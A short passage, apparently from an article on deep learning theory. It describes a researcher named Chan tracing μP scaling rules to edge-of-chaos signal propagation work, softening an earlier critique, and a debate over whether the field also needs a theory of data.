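Within days, Chan partly changed position. After rereading the literature, Chan traced μP back to the work on signals in random networks by Poole, Schoenholz and colleagues, which led to the idea of the edge of chaos. Chan now said this line of work had made cumulative progress and falsifiable predictions that were confirmed in practice, and admitted having judged the field a bit too harshly. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) also calls μP a notable achievement of modern theory.

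Chan thinks the field is still far from an established theory of why networks with more weights than examples generalise, or of which features they learn. The scaling rules don't address either question. They control the size of signals and updates without reference to what the data contain, and they don't use theorems about local minima or counts of saddle points. Some critics conclude that the field needs a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues reply that it needs both, because a theory of data would still have to be combined with an account of how a network learns from the data.
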